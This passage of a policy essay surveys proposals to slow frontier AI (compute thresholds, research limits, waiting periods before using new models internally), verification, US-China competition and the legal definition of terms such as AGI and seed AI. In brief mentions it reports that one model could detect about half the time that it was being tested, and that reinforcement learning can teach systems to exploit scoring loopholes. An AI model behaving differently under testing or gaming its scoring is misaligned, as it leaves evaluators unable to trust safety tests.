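One reply is that the most advanced systems will need more computing power even as models of a given quality become cheaper. In a February 2025 interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Schneider asked Amodei about the cheap and capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Amodei said that the cost of a given quality of model was falling about fourfold a year, but that companies were raising their spending faster than that because better models were so valuable. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they would go from 10^26 FLOP today to about 10^28 in three years, and the most advanced systems would still need enormous data centres.

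Whether this helps depends on what the control is for. A government that wants to know who has the most advanced AI can keep watching the largest data centres, and could even raise its threshold. But if it wants to keep people from getting a particular ability, such as designing a dangerous virus, it has to lower the threshold every year. Barnett worries about the second case, because a model that is dangerous today will be just as dangerous when a small company can train it.

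Small clusters might also benefit less from algorithmic progress than the averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch from older networks to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Someone with 130 chips would gain less from changes like these than a company with 29,000. The finding also suggests that a cap on compute would slow measured algorithmic progress, because part of it came from scaling up.

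A small developer also needs to know the best methods, and leading companies no longer publish many of them. Barnett and Scher therefore ask how governments could help companies protect "algorithmic secrets" as well as the models. If the methods stay secret, the requirement falls more slowly for outsiders than for the company that discovered them.

Others would gradually stop relying on training compute. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company wants to switch to capability thresholds later because it expects dangerous models to need less compute. The revenue and spending minimums would exempt a small team with a new idea, however capable its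 system.

OpenAI's proposal to use pretraining loss also accounts for better methods, which lower the loss even without extra compute. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.7, but can't predict which ones and may not be testing for them. A limit on loss could make developers stop before they reach that range.

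Loss is probably a better guide to progress than compute alone, as a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz argues, because efficiency accounts for so much of the acceleration. But it doesn't reflect what developers add after pretraining, and it is harder for outsiders to check. An inspector can count chips, but has to rely on the company or get access to the model to learn its loss.

### Limits on research

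A long halt would have to cover research as well as computing power. Barnett and Scher think people might need decades to learn how to build superhuman AI safely. Even if the compute needed to train a given system fell only threefold a year, it would fall almost 60,000-fold in ten years, and a single H100 could then train the system in the example. Barnett therefore expects governments would need some restrictions on AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

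The restrictions would cover work that makes AI more capable in general or makes distributed training easier. Governments could enforce them by tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. But researchers might move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state might hide a programme in a classified laboratory. Barnett replies that few people can currently advance the frontier, so others would probably notice if several of them disappeared into a secret project.

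That reply works better for the scaling route than for a breakthrough from first principles. Governments can identify the people who now train frontier models, but the person with the missing insight might be a mathematician or neuroscientist whom nobody thinks of as an AI researcher, and might publish the idea before anyone realises it is dangerous. Barnett rates both new paradigms and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn a method. Preventing every such discovery would mean restricting a lot of harmless science.

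Restrictions on people would also lose most of their effect if AI could do the research. A capable enough model could find better methods just by running, without a new training run that would cross a compute threshold. Barnett therefore wants the controls in place before anyone trains such a model.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, also wants to slow research and proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under its plan, the United States and China would jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years and check that neither cheats. Semafor's *View* calls the plan unrealistic because it needs world leaders to put aside politics and self-interest, but agrees that existing AI could support years of innovation and growth during a pause.

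Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. A ban on a level of ability would legally cover every route, but to enforce it, officials would have to find a project first, and they would be much more likely to find one that needed a huge data centre.

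### Limits on internal use

Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 address a more immediate worry, that a company's models will soon build their successors without human involvement. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt from the wait.

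He also wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, a period an agency could extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying the wait would keep the process from "accelerating out of control".

A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make research 20% faster, researchers who wait 14 days lose only 2.3 days, since they still do work that would have taken 11.7 days with the new model. If the new model would double their speed, they lose seven days. The wait therefore slows a company most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is when slowing it matters most. The losses also add up over successive models.

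Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of waiting. If a company kept up the 14-day wait throughout the acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

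The training delay has much less effect. Lifland's median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the six-week delay, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than the one planned for November.

All these figures depend on one group's model, and Naam's comparison with real work at OpenAI and Google suggests that the group's earlier forecasts overestimated the speed of progress. The estimates are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates. They also don't include the effects of what Anthropic did with the time. Amodei says the company moved people to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. That might reduce the risk of theft or sabotage even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon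 as they would have otherwise.

### Who would check?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the training delay, because outsiders never saw the original start date or the planned work. Anthropic did tell investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough for training to resume.

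The 14-day wait has a similar weakness because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety. For example, a tool that finds mistakes in training data could make the next model both more honest and more capable. Amodei's proposed law would put independent evaluators inside every frontier company, with about the same access as employees. They could check how staff were using a new model during the wait. But Mowshowitz observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies that already let evaluators in have not given them full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

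Competition also makes voluntary limits hard to keep, because a company that holds back gives its rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI later released Astra even though outside testers couldn't tell whether it was safe. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough and compares the rules he wants to those for aircraft and medicines.

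Amodei and Lifland disagree about what the law should limit. Amodei would let an agency block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research and development. The case for capability thresholds is that they target the danger directly and don't become outdated when methods improve. But they depend on tests, and about half the time Astra could detect that it was being tested. A cap on research compute is easier to measure, but AI that chooses experiments well could make more progress with the same amount of compute.

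### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Amodei calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. This objection applies to every limit that only one country adopts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down somewhat and still stay ahead, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies. They train on the outputs of American models, copy efficiency gains that others have already proved, and pick up ideas that leak out.

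By this account, limits on compute or on AI-led research would use up some, but probably not all, of the American lead. Lifland doubts that this would be enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. The United States would therefore probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

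An agreement about internal research would be harder to verify than one about data centres, because each side would need to know how the other's companies used their models. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, are not convinced that governments should slow AI down, since a delay would also postpone benefits such as new medical treatments. But they think automated research could become dangerous enough to justify a slowdown. In that case, they would set thresholds for severe risk and encourage companies that cross them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

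In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend preparations that should be worth making even if automated research never becomes a serious danger. These preparations would give governments more information about how companies use AI in research, and speed up work on technology that lets countries check each other's compliance. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that governments have to start now, because otherwise they could not carry out the plan if they later decided they needed it.

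## What do these words do in policy debates and in law?

A government that wants to limit AI-led research or large training runs has to define which systems and companies the limits cover. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes two effects of word choice. A word can frame a debate by making one feature of the technology seem the most important. Once a word is in a statute, its definition also determines who has to comply.

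Framing affects which policy questions people consider, even when no one argues for the frame. People who expect advanced AI to come from brain-computer interfaces will think about medical consent, liability and employers who monitor their workers' brains. People who expect it to come from robots will turn to existing debates about robot law, and those who expect it to come from scaling will focus on counting chips.

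A legal definition is blunter, because a law that covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP applies to one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 but not to one trained with 9 × 10^25, even if no user could tell them apart. Judges also have to interpret the definition, and Maas points out that courts in many countries go by a term's ordinary meaning, which can differ from what experts mean. That would make all three route terms awkward in a statute that didn't define them carefully. "Prosaic" ordinarily means dull, "seed" suggests farming or start-up funding, and "de novo" already has a legal meaning, since a court that reviews a case de novo considers it afresh.

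### Do policymakers and researchers mean the same thing by AI?

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) compares how policymakers and AI researchers define AI. Following a standard textbook, it sorts definitions by whether they concern thinking or behaviour and whether they measure a system against people or against an ideal. For example, "doing things that take intelligence when people do them" measures a system against people, while "achieving the goals it is given" measures it against an ideal.

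Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers twice. In the first survey, 18 of the 98 participants wrote a definition of AI, and 72% of those definitions used an ideal standard. In the second, 86 researchers chose among four definitions, and 65% picked one with an ideal standard. Krafft and colleagues then examined 40 policy documents from 2017 to 2019. Of the definitions in those documents, 57% compared AI with people. Fifteen documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

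The researchers agreed more about examples than about definitions. Nearly all counted Apple's assistant Siri as AI, 80% counted cameras that read licence plates, and nobody counted binoculars. They split over the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Government employees in an earlier study had not thought of licence-plate readers as AI, so a city that passed rules for "AI" might never apply them to a system most researchers would include.

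Krafft and colleagues worried that comparing AI with people would draw attention to hypothetical future systems and away from harm that existing ones were already doing, but they didn't test whether it does. Companies and campaign groups wrote some of the documents, so the documents are an imperfect guide to what lawmakers think. The argument is also dated, because anyone can now buy products that match human performance on many tasks, and the comparison no longer applies only to hypothetical systems.

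According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), every drafter faces two trade-offs, one between technical and human-based vocabulary and the other over how broad the scope should be. "De novo AGI" and "prosaic AGI" mix the two vocabularies because each joins a technical word to "AGI", which compares a system with a person.

### Which country is ahead?

A definition can also change who seems to be ahead in AI. Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020), in *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, compared three ways of finding AI papers among research published since 2010: a list of more than a hundred keywords, a machine learning method that weighted each keyword, and a language model trained on the subject labels researchers give their own papers. The three methods agreed on only 19% of the papers that at least one of them selected. They agreed on 32% of the most-cited papers, so some of the disagreement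 was about less-cited work.

Murdick and colleagues then counted each country's share of the most-cited 1% of papers. By their preferred method, China overtook the United States in 2018, whereas the Allen Institute for AI had projected 2025. The definition of AI explains only part of the gap, because the two analyses also assigned papers to countries and handled ties differently.

Comparing fields within one method is cleaner. China took the lead in computer vision in 2017 and in robotics in 2019, but had not taken it in language processing by the end of the data. In 2020, a politician could therefore have used accurate figures about "AI" either to argue for more American research funding, by citing vision, or to argue that the worry was exaggerated, by citing language.

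The route people expect also affects which measure they use to compare countries. A country could rank first in data centres, which matter most for scaling, and third in the mathematicians and neuroscientists who might supply a new insight.

### The dispute over "AGI"

De novo AGI and prosaic AGI inherit any problems with the word "AGI", which has drawn a lot of criticism recently. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six traps that the word makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people all say they want to build AGI but mean different things by it. Another is the assumption that the goal is purely technical, but OpenAI's definition, for example, refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which involves a judgement about which abilities matter. A third, generality debt, is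 describing a tool as general and so putting off deciding what it is for. The paper recommends that researchers pursue several specific goals instead.

Others have taken the argument to policymakers. Milton Mueller, who had earlier called AGI a meaningless concept, published *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December 2025. (Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 collection has the same main title.) The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews many debates about what AI is doing to society. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, published in Tech Policy Press by one of Blili-Hamelin's co-authors, urges policymakers to be especially suspicious of industry-backed proposals that treat AGI as obviously in the public interest.

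A commentary in *Nature* claimed that AGI had already arrived. It argued that people should judge machines by the standard they use for one another, which doesn't require perfection, and that language models are broad and capable enough to meet it. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) replied that this is true only "if we squint". Salvaggio traces the claim to functionalism, a theory of mind that emphasizes how a system behaves and has influenced thinking about AI since Turing.

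Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows how one system can be AGI and not AGI at once. The test case is the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The results, based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, depend on what a definition measures:

- By performance on tasks, the claim holds.
- By a profile modelled on human intelligence tests, it fails, because the systems had large gaps such as poor long-term memory.
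- By how efficiently a system learns new skills, it also fails.
- By economic effect, nobody can say without evidence that AI is replacing workers.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another person might get different results. But the conclusion about power doesn't depend on those choices. Whoever sets the working definition of AGI decides when it has "arrived", and can therefore trigger or postpone any rule or contract that depends on its arrival. A company could truthfully tell investors that it is close to AGI and tell a regulator that it is far from it, by using a different definition each time.

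Maas partly defends the word "AGI" by pointing out that "energy" and "the environment" aren't precisely defined either, yet countries still have energy policies. Several leading companies also say they intend to build AGI. The public can ask whether it wants them to, even if it doubts they will succeed, and that is hard to ask without the word. This is a good reason to keep "AGI" in public debate, but a statute needs a term precise enough to determine whether a particular company has crossed a legal threshold.

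### The words that reached Washington

American politicians have mostly left the route terms out of the names of their proposals. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a FRONTIER Act, an AI Kill Switch Act, a Stop Rogue AI Act and a planned ban on "superintelligence". President Trump's Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary vetting of new models in June 2026, uses the term "advanced" AI, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. These words describe how capable a system is, how it behaves or what someone should be able to do to it.

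Self-improvement is the one route that people outside the field now discuss by name. Fist and Khan, for instance, ask in their title whether governments should "pace" it. But they are writing about companies that use AI to develop AI, not about a program designed from the start to rewrite itself. The idea behind seed AI has therefore entered the policy debate in a changed form and without its original name.

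"Frontier" has become the standard word for the systems that worry people most, and it has at least three meanings. It can refer to models above a compute threshold, models that match or exceed the best of the day, or models with particular dangerous abilities. A compute threshold measures how much computation went into a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do. The standard set by the best models keeps rising, so last year's frontier model drops out of the category although it is as dangerous as before. A list of dangerous abilities doesn't change as models improve, but someone has to know how to test for each ability, and the list can't include abilities that nobody has thought of.

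### What do the laws cover?

Some of the best-known rules and proposals combine these approaches.

| Rule | What brings a system or company under it | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | A general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP | Capability, with compute as a stand-in |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Compute and company size |
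| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | Compute, cost and origin |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | A frontier model, with duties that vary by system or company | Capability or company size, depending on the account |
| Sanders and Casar's planned ban | AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate people | Capability |

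None of these definitions uses the terms de novo AGI, prosaic AGI or seed AI. Each would cover any system that met its test, whatever route its developers took. In practice, though, a compute threshold suits systems built by scaling and could miss one based on a new insight that works on ordinary hardware.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP allows for some error. A company whose model passes it can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The Act's preamble also mentions models that train other models as a possible source of systemic risk. This is close to the idea of a seed AI, but a company doesn't come under the rules just by using AI to train AI.

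California's law has no test for self-improvement either, but it requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and to send summaries to a state office. This could matter for AI-led research on unreleased models. The law also requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, which suggests that legislators expect the 10^26 threshold to become outdated.

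New York's bill came closest to naming a way of making AI, because it addressed distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. The resulting model can be nearly as capable with a small fraction of the computing power, so a threshold on training compute would miss it. Legislators dealt with this by basing coverage on which model it was distilled from. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that would bring it closer to California's law.

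The scope of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is hard to determine from press accounts. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, writes that the bill could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. WLRN reports that the bill's audit and assessment requirements depend on a company's revenue and resources. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that obligations depend on what a system can do, with the lightest ones for companies that only use other companies' AI. Both reports could be right, since a law can use one test to select systems and another to select companies, as California's does.

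The bill grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. According to Saxena, this provision drew the most opposition. The distinction between building and using models is hard to apply to AI-led research, because a company that uses one model to train the next is doing both.

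Sanders and Casar's definition of "superintelligence" includes AI that only matches people, which others would call AGI. Most writers keep the word for AI that far surpasses people. It is also unclear which people and which tasks count, since a system might be better than every lawyer at finding precedents but worse than most children at packing a suitcase.

### Company thresholds for automated research

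Companies' own rules come closer to the idea of seed AI. Maas quotes an early definition of autonomous AI research as a model whose parameters would give "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". The worry is that a criminal group or hostile state could steal the model and use it to build something worse.

Later thresholds apply to the developer's own progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two levels in its category for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "high" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the "critical" level if it can do AI research at a superhuman level, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

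Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in spring 2025, used effective compute. It estimated that the effective compute behind the world's best model had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The higher threshold was two years of such growth within one year, which is

35 × 35 = 1,225,

or roughly a thousandfold. The 45-fold yearly rise that OpenAI's pretraining loss very roughly implies for 2026 is nowhere near this threshold.

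These tests have an advantage over the term "seed AI" because they apply regardless of what the designers intended. A language model that turns out to be good at research would count as much as a program built for the purpose. Their weakness is that the warning may come late. A company that has to observe several months of fivefold progress before it reaches the critical level may have gone through more than a year's worth of development by then. OpenAI's alternative test, a superhuman AI researcher, should give earlier warning but is harder to define. The companies also wrote these thresholds, judge whether they have reached them and can change them.

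### When a definition stops serving its purpose

Laws often regulate something easy to identify in place of something hard to identify. A law fails when this substitute doesn't match the law's purpose. Maas calls this failure governance misspecification, and it happens because the drafters misunderstood the technology or because the technology changed.

The United States had this problem with computers in the 1990s. It controlled exports of "high-performance computers" to keep rivals from getting machines that would help their armed forces. The first threshold was 195 million theoretical operations a second. If computers double in speed every 18 months, the threshold would have to rise about 100-fold in ten years, to almost 20 billion, to keep its place in the market. The government updated it six times within a decade, but the controls still became less and less effective at denying rivals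 the computing power they needed. They may also have harmed national security by holding back American computer makers.

The "in orbit" clause of the Outer Space Treaty failed in a different way from the export threshold, which gradually became outdated as computing advanced. In the 1960s, governments wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and the treaty banned placing them in orbit. The Soviet Union developed a system that could send a nuclear warhead along part of an orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circle. Strictly speaking, the warhead was never in orbit, so the system avoided the treaty's wording while going against its purpose.

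A compute threshold for AI can fail in both of these ways, and the first can make it cover both too much and too little. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold covers more models that are far behind the leaders. The same thing happened to the export controls. Better methods also reduce the compute that a dangerous ability requires, so the threshold misses models it was supposed to cover. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the lagging models but also miss more of the dangerous ones. The 1990s regulators faced less of a dilemma because they were controlling computing power itself.

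The second kind of failure can occur when a company exploits loopholes in the law. A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay just under a 10^26 threshold, or distil a small model from a large one in a place where the law doesn't cover distillation.

Terms for routes to advanced AI could fail in the same ways. Suppose a law written in 2005 had defined dangerous AI as a program that rewrites its own source code, a reasonable reading of the seed AI literature at the time. The law would have covered some harmless experiments and missed the language models of 2026, which help to develop their successors without editing themselves.

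Waiting until the technology is better understood also has a drawback. Maas cites the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology's impacts and limits are hard to foresee early on, when rules would be easiest to introduce. Drafters also tend to copy definitions, so a poor one can spread well beyond the law it came from. Garcia, Tursman and Dalton (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026*, trace the later history of the definition of AI in a defence act named after Senator John McCain. Part of that definition refers to systems designed to think or act like a human, "including cognitive architectures and neural networks". In related work, Garcia and Tursman warn that lawmakers recycle definitions throughout the legislative process and that this affects enforcement.

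### Could a law use the three terms?

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) sets out six requirements for a legal definition. It should not cover cases that don't need regulation or leave out cases that do. It should also be precise, understandable to people without expert knowledge, practicable (officials can apply it with little effort, using information they typically have) and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. Schuett derives the first four from legal principles in the EU and the United States, such as proportionality and legal certainty, and treats the last two as good practice.

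Schuett finds that existing definitions of "AI" clearly meet only the last of these, flexibility. Later evidence supports the complaint about breadth. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel (2025) analysed a hundred definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used a definition that would count a sundial as AI, presumably because a sundial takes in information from its surroundings and produces an output that people act on. A third of the jurisdictions had no definition.

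The next table applies Schuett's requirements to the three route terms. The scores are a matter of judgement, as Schuett says of similar ones.

| Requirement | De novo AGI | Prosaic AGI | Seed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out harmless cases | Partly: it covers safe AGI as well as dangerous AGI | Partly, for the same reason | No: it covers toy programs that rewrite themselves |
| Includes dangerous cases | No: it misses AGI based on the brain and, on the narrow reading, AGI from existing methods | No: it misses an AGI that needed one new idea | No: it misses a model that improves itself although nobody designed it to |
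| Precise | No: it has a broad and a narrow reading | No: nobody has an agreed test for a new idea about intelligence | Partly: intentions are fairly clear, but "strongly self-improving" is not |
| Understandable | No | No: the everyday meaning misleads | Partly: self-improvement is easy to grasp, but "seed" is not |
| Practicable | Partly: developers know whether they copied a brain | No: developers may find out only afterwards what they needed | Partly: plans and records would show much of it |
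| Flexible | Partly: a new design can still be de novo, but hybrids blur the line | No: "existing methods" changes every year | Yes: it doesn't depend on a technique |

"Prosaic AGI" is the least suited of the three terms to legal use. It serves Christiano's original purpose well, because a researcher can choose what to work on based on how likely prosaic AGI is, but a company needs to know for certain whether it has to file a report. If a law applied only to AGI built without new ideas, a company could avoid it by arguing that one of its inventions was profound, and the regulator would have to argue that the work was routine.

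"De novo AGI" has a similar flaw on the narrow reading, because a company would want to look less original. The broad reading is easier to apply but serves little purpose, since almost every AI system in use today would count as "de novo" and the term would exclude little more than "AGI" does alone.

Seed AI does best, mainly because self-improvement is something a system does, so people can look for it. Schuett similarly concludes that the generality of an AGI's intelligence is probably too vague to define in law, and that lawmakers could instead define abilities that might lead to AGI. Schuett's example is recursive self-improvement, defined as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance".

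This definition is simple, but it would need work before it went into a statute. It would cover a chess program that gets better by playing against itself and a spam filter that learns from its mistakes, since both iteratively improve their own performance. Neither is recursive in Yampolskiy's sense, because they don't get better at improving. The definition might also miss the case that matters most now. When a company's model trains a different model to replace it, a lawyer could argue that no agent has improved "its own" performance. That argument would be even easier to make about Drexler's market of AI services.

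A rule could avoid much of this by covering an activity, such as using AI to do most of the research and development for a more capable general-purpose model. Nobody would have to decide what counts as the same agent or what the designers originally intended. An official would still have to decide what "most" means, which, like Anthropic's figure of 26%, depends on how someone divides the work into tasks. But the official could consult the company's existing records of that work, and would have no records that could settle whether an idea was qualitatively new.

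### The case for naming the technology

Schuett sees some merit in technical wording. Terms such as "reinforcement learning" are precise, developers understand them, and people can easily check whether a system uses the technique. Terms for techniques meet these three requirements as well as terms for capabilities do, and much better than "AI" does. Some risks also come from a particular technique. Reinforcement learning can teach a system to exploit loopholes in how it is scored, so a rule about checking for such loopholes makes sense for systems trained that way and for few others. Maas adds that terms for routes keep the debate close to current research.

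The usual objection to writing a route into law is that techniques change. Schuett's discussion of AGI centers on this point, citing Christiano's 2016 argument for prosaic AGI as one side of an open debate about whether today's techniques will be enough. Since nobody knows, Schuett concludes that a law on AGI shouldn't rely exclusively on specific techniques. The case for writing a route into law therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that AGI will come by that route.

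The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI as software developed with techniques listed in an annex, which included machine learning, statistical methods and logic-based systems. Schuett thought that this list and another of high-risk uses determined what the law covered, and that the term "AI" was an "empty shell". The final Act dropped the list of techniques. It also gained rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had hardly considered because it sorted systems mainly by intended use. The list of techniques would have covered language models well enough, but the drafters had not expected a single model to have thousands of uses.

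Schuett prefers to combine elements, as in a rule for facial recognition (a use) by police (a setting) with supervised learning (a technique). For advanced AI, the obvious combination is compute and capability, but the effect depends on how a law combines them. Suppose developers train 1,000 models in a year, of which 20 are dangerous. A compute threshold covers 40 models, including 16 of the dangerous ones. If the threshold alone defines the law's scope, the law imposes heavy duties on 24 harmless models and misses four dangerous ones. If exceeding the threshold only triggers a capability test, and the test is accurate, the law can exempt the 24 harmless models from those duties.

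A second test can clear harmless models above the threshold, but it can't find the four dangerous ones below it, because nobody tests those. The law needs another way to cover those models, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model that falls below the threshold. That power will matter more as methods improve. If the same threshold later catches only ten of the 20 dangerous models, the regulator will have to find the other ten itself. It won't find a model that a company uses only for its own research unless someone inside the company reports it or the law gives inspectors access.
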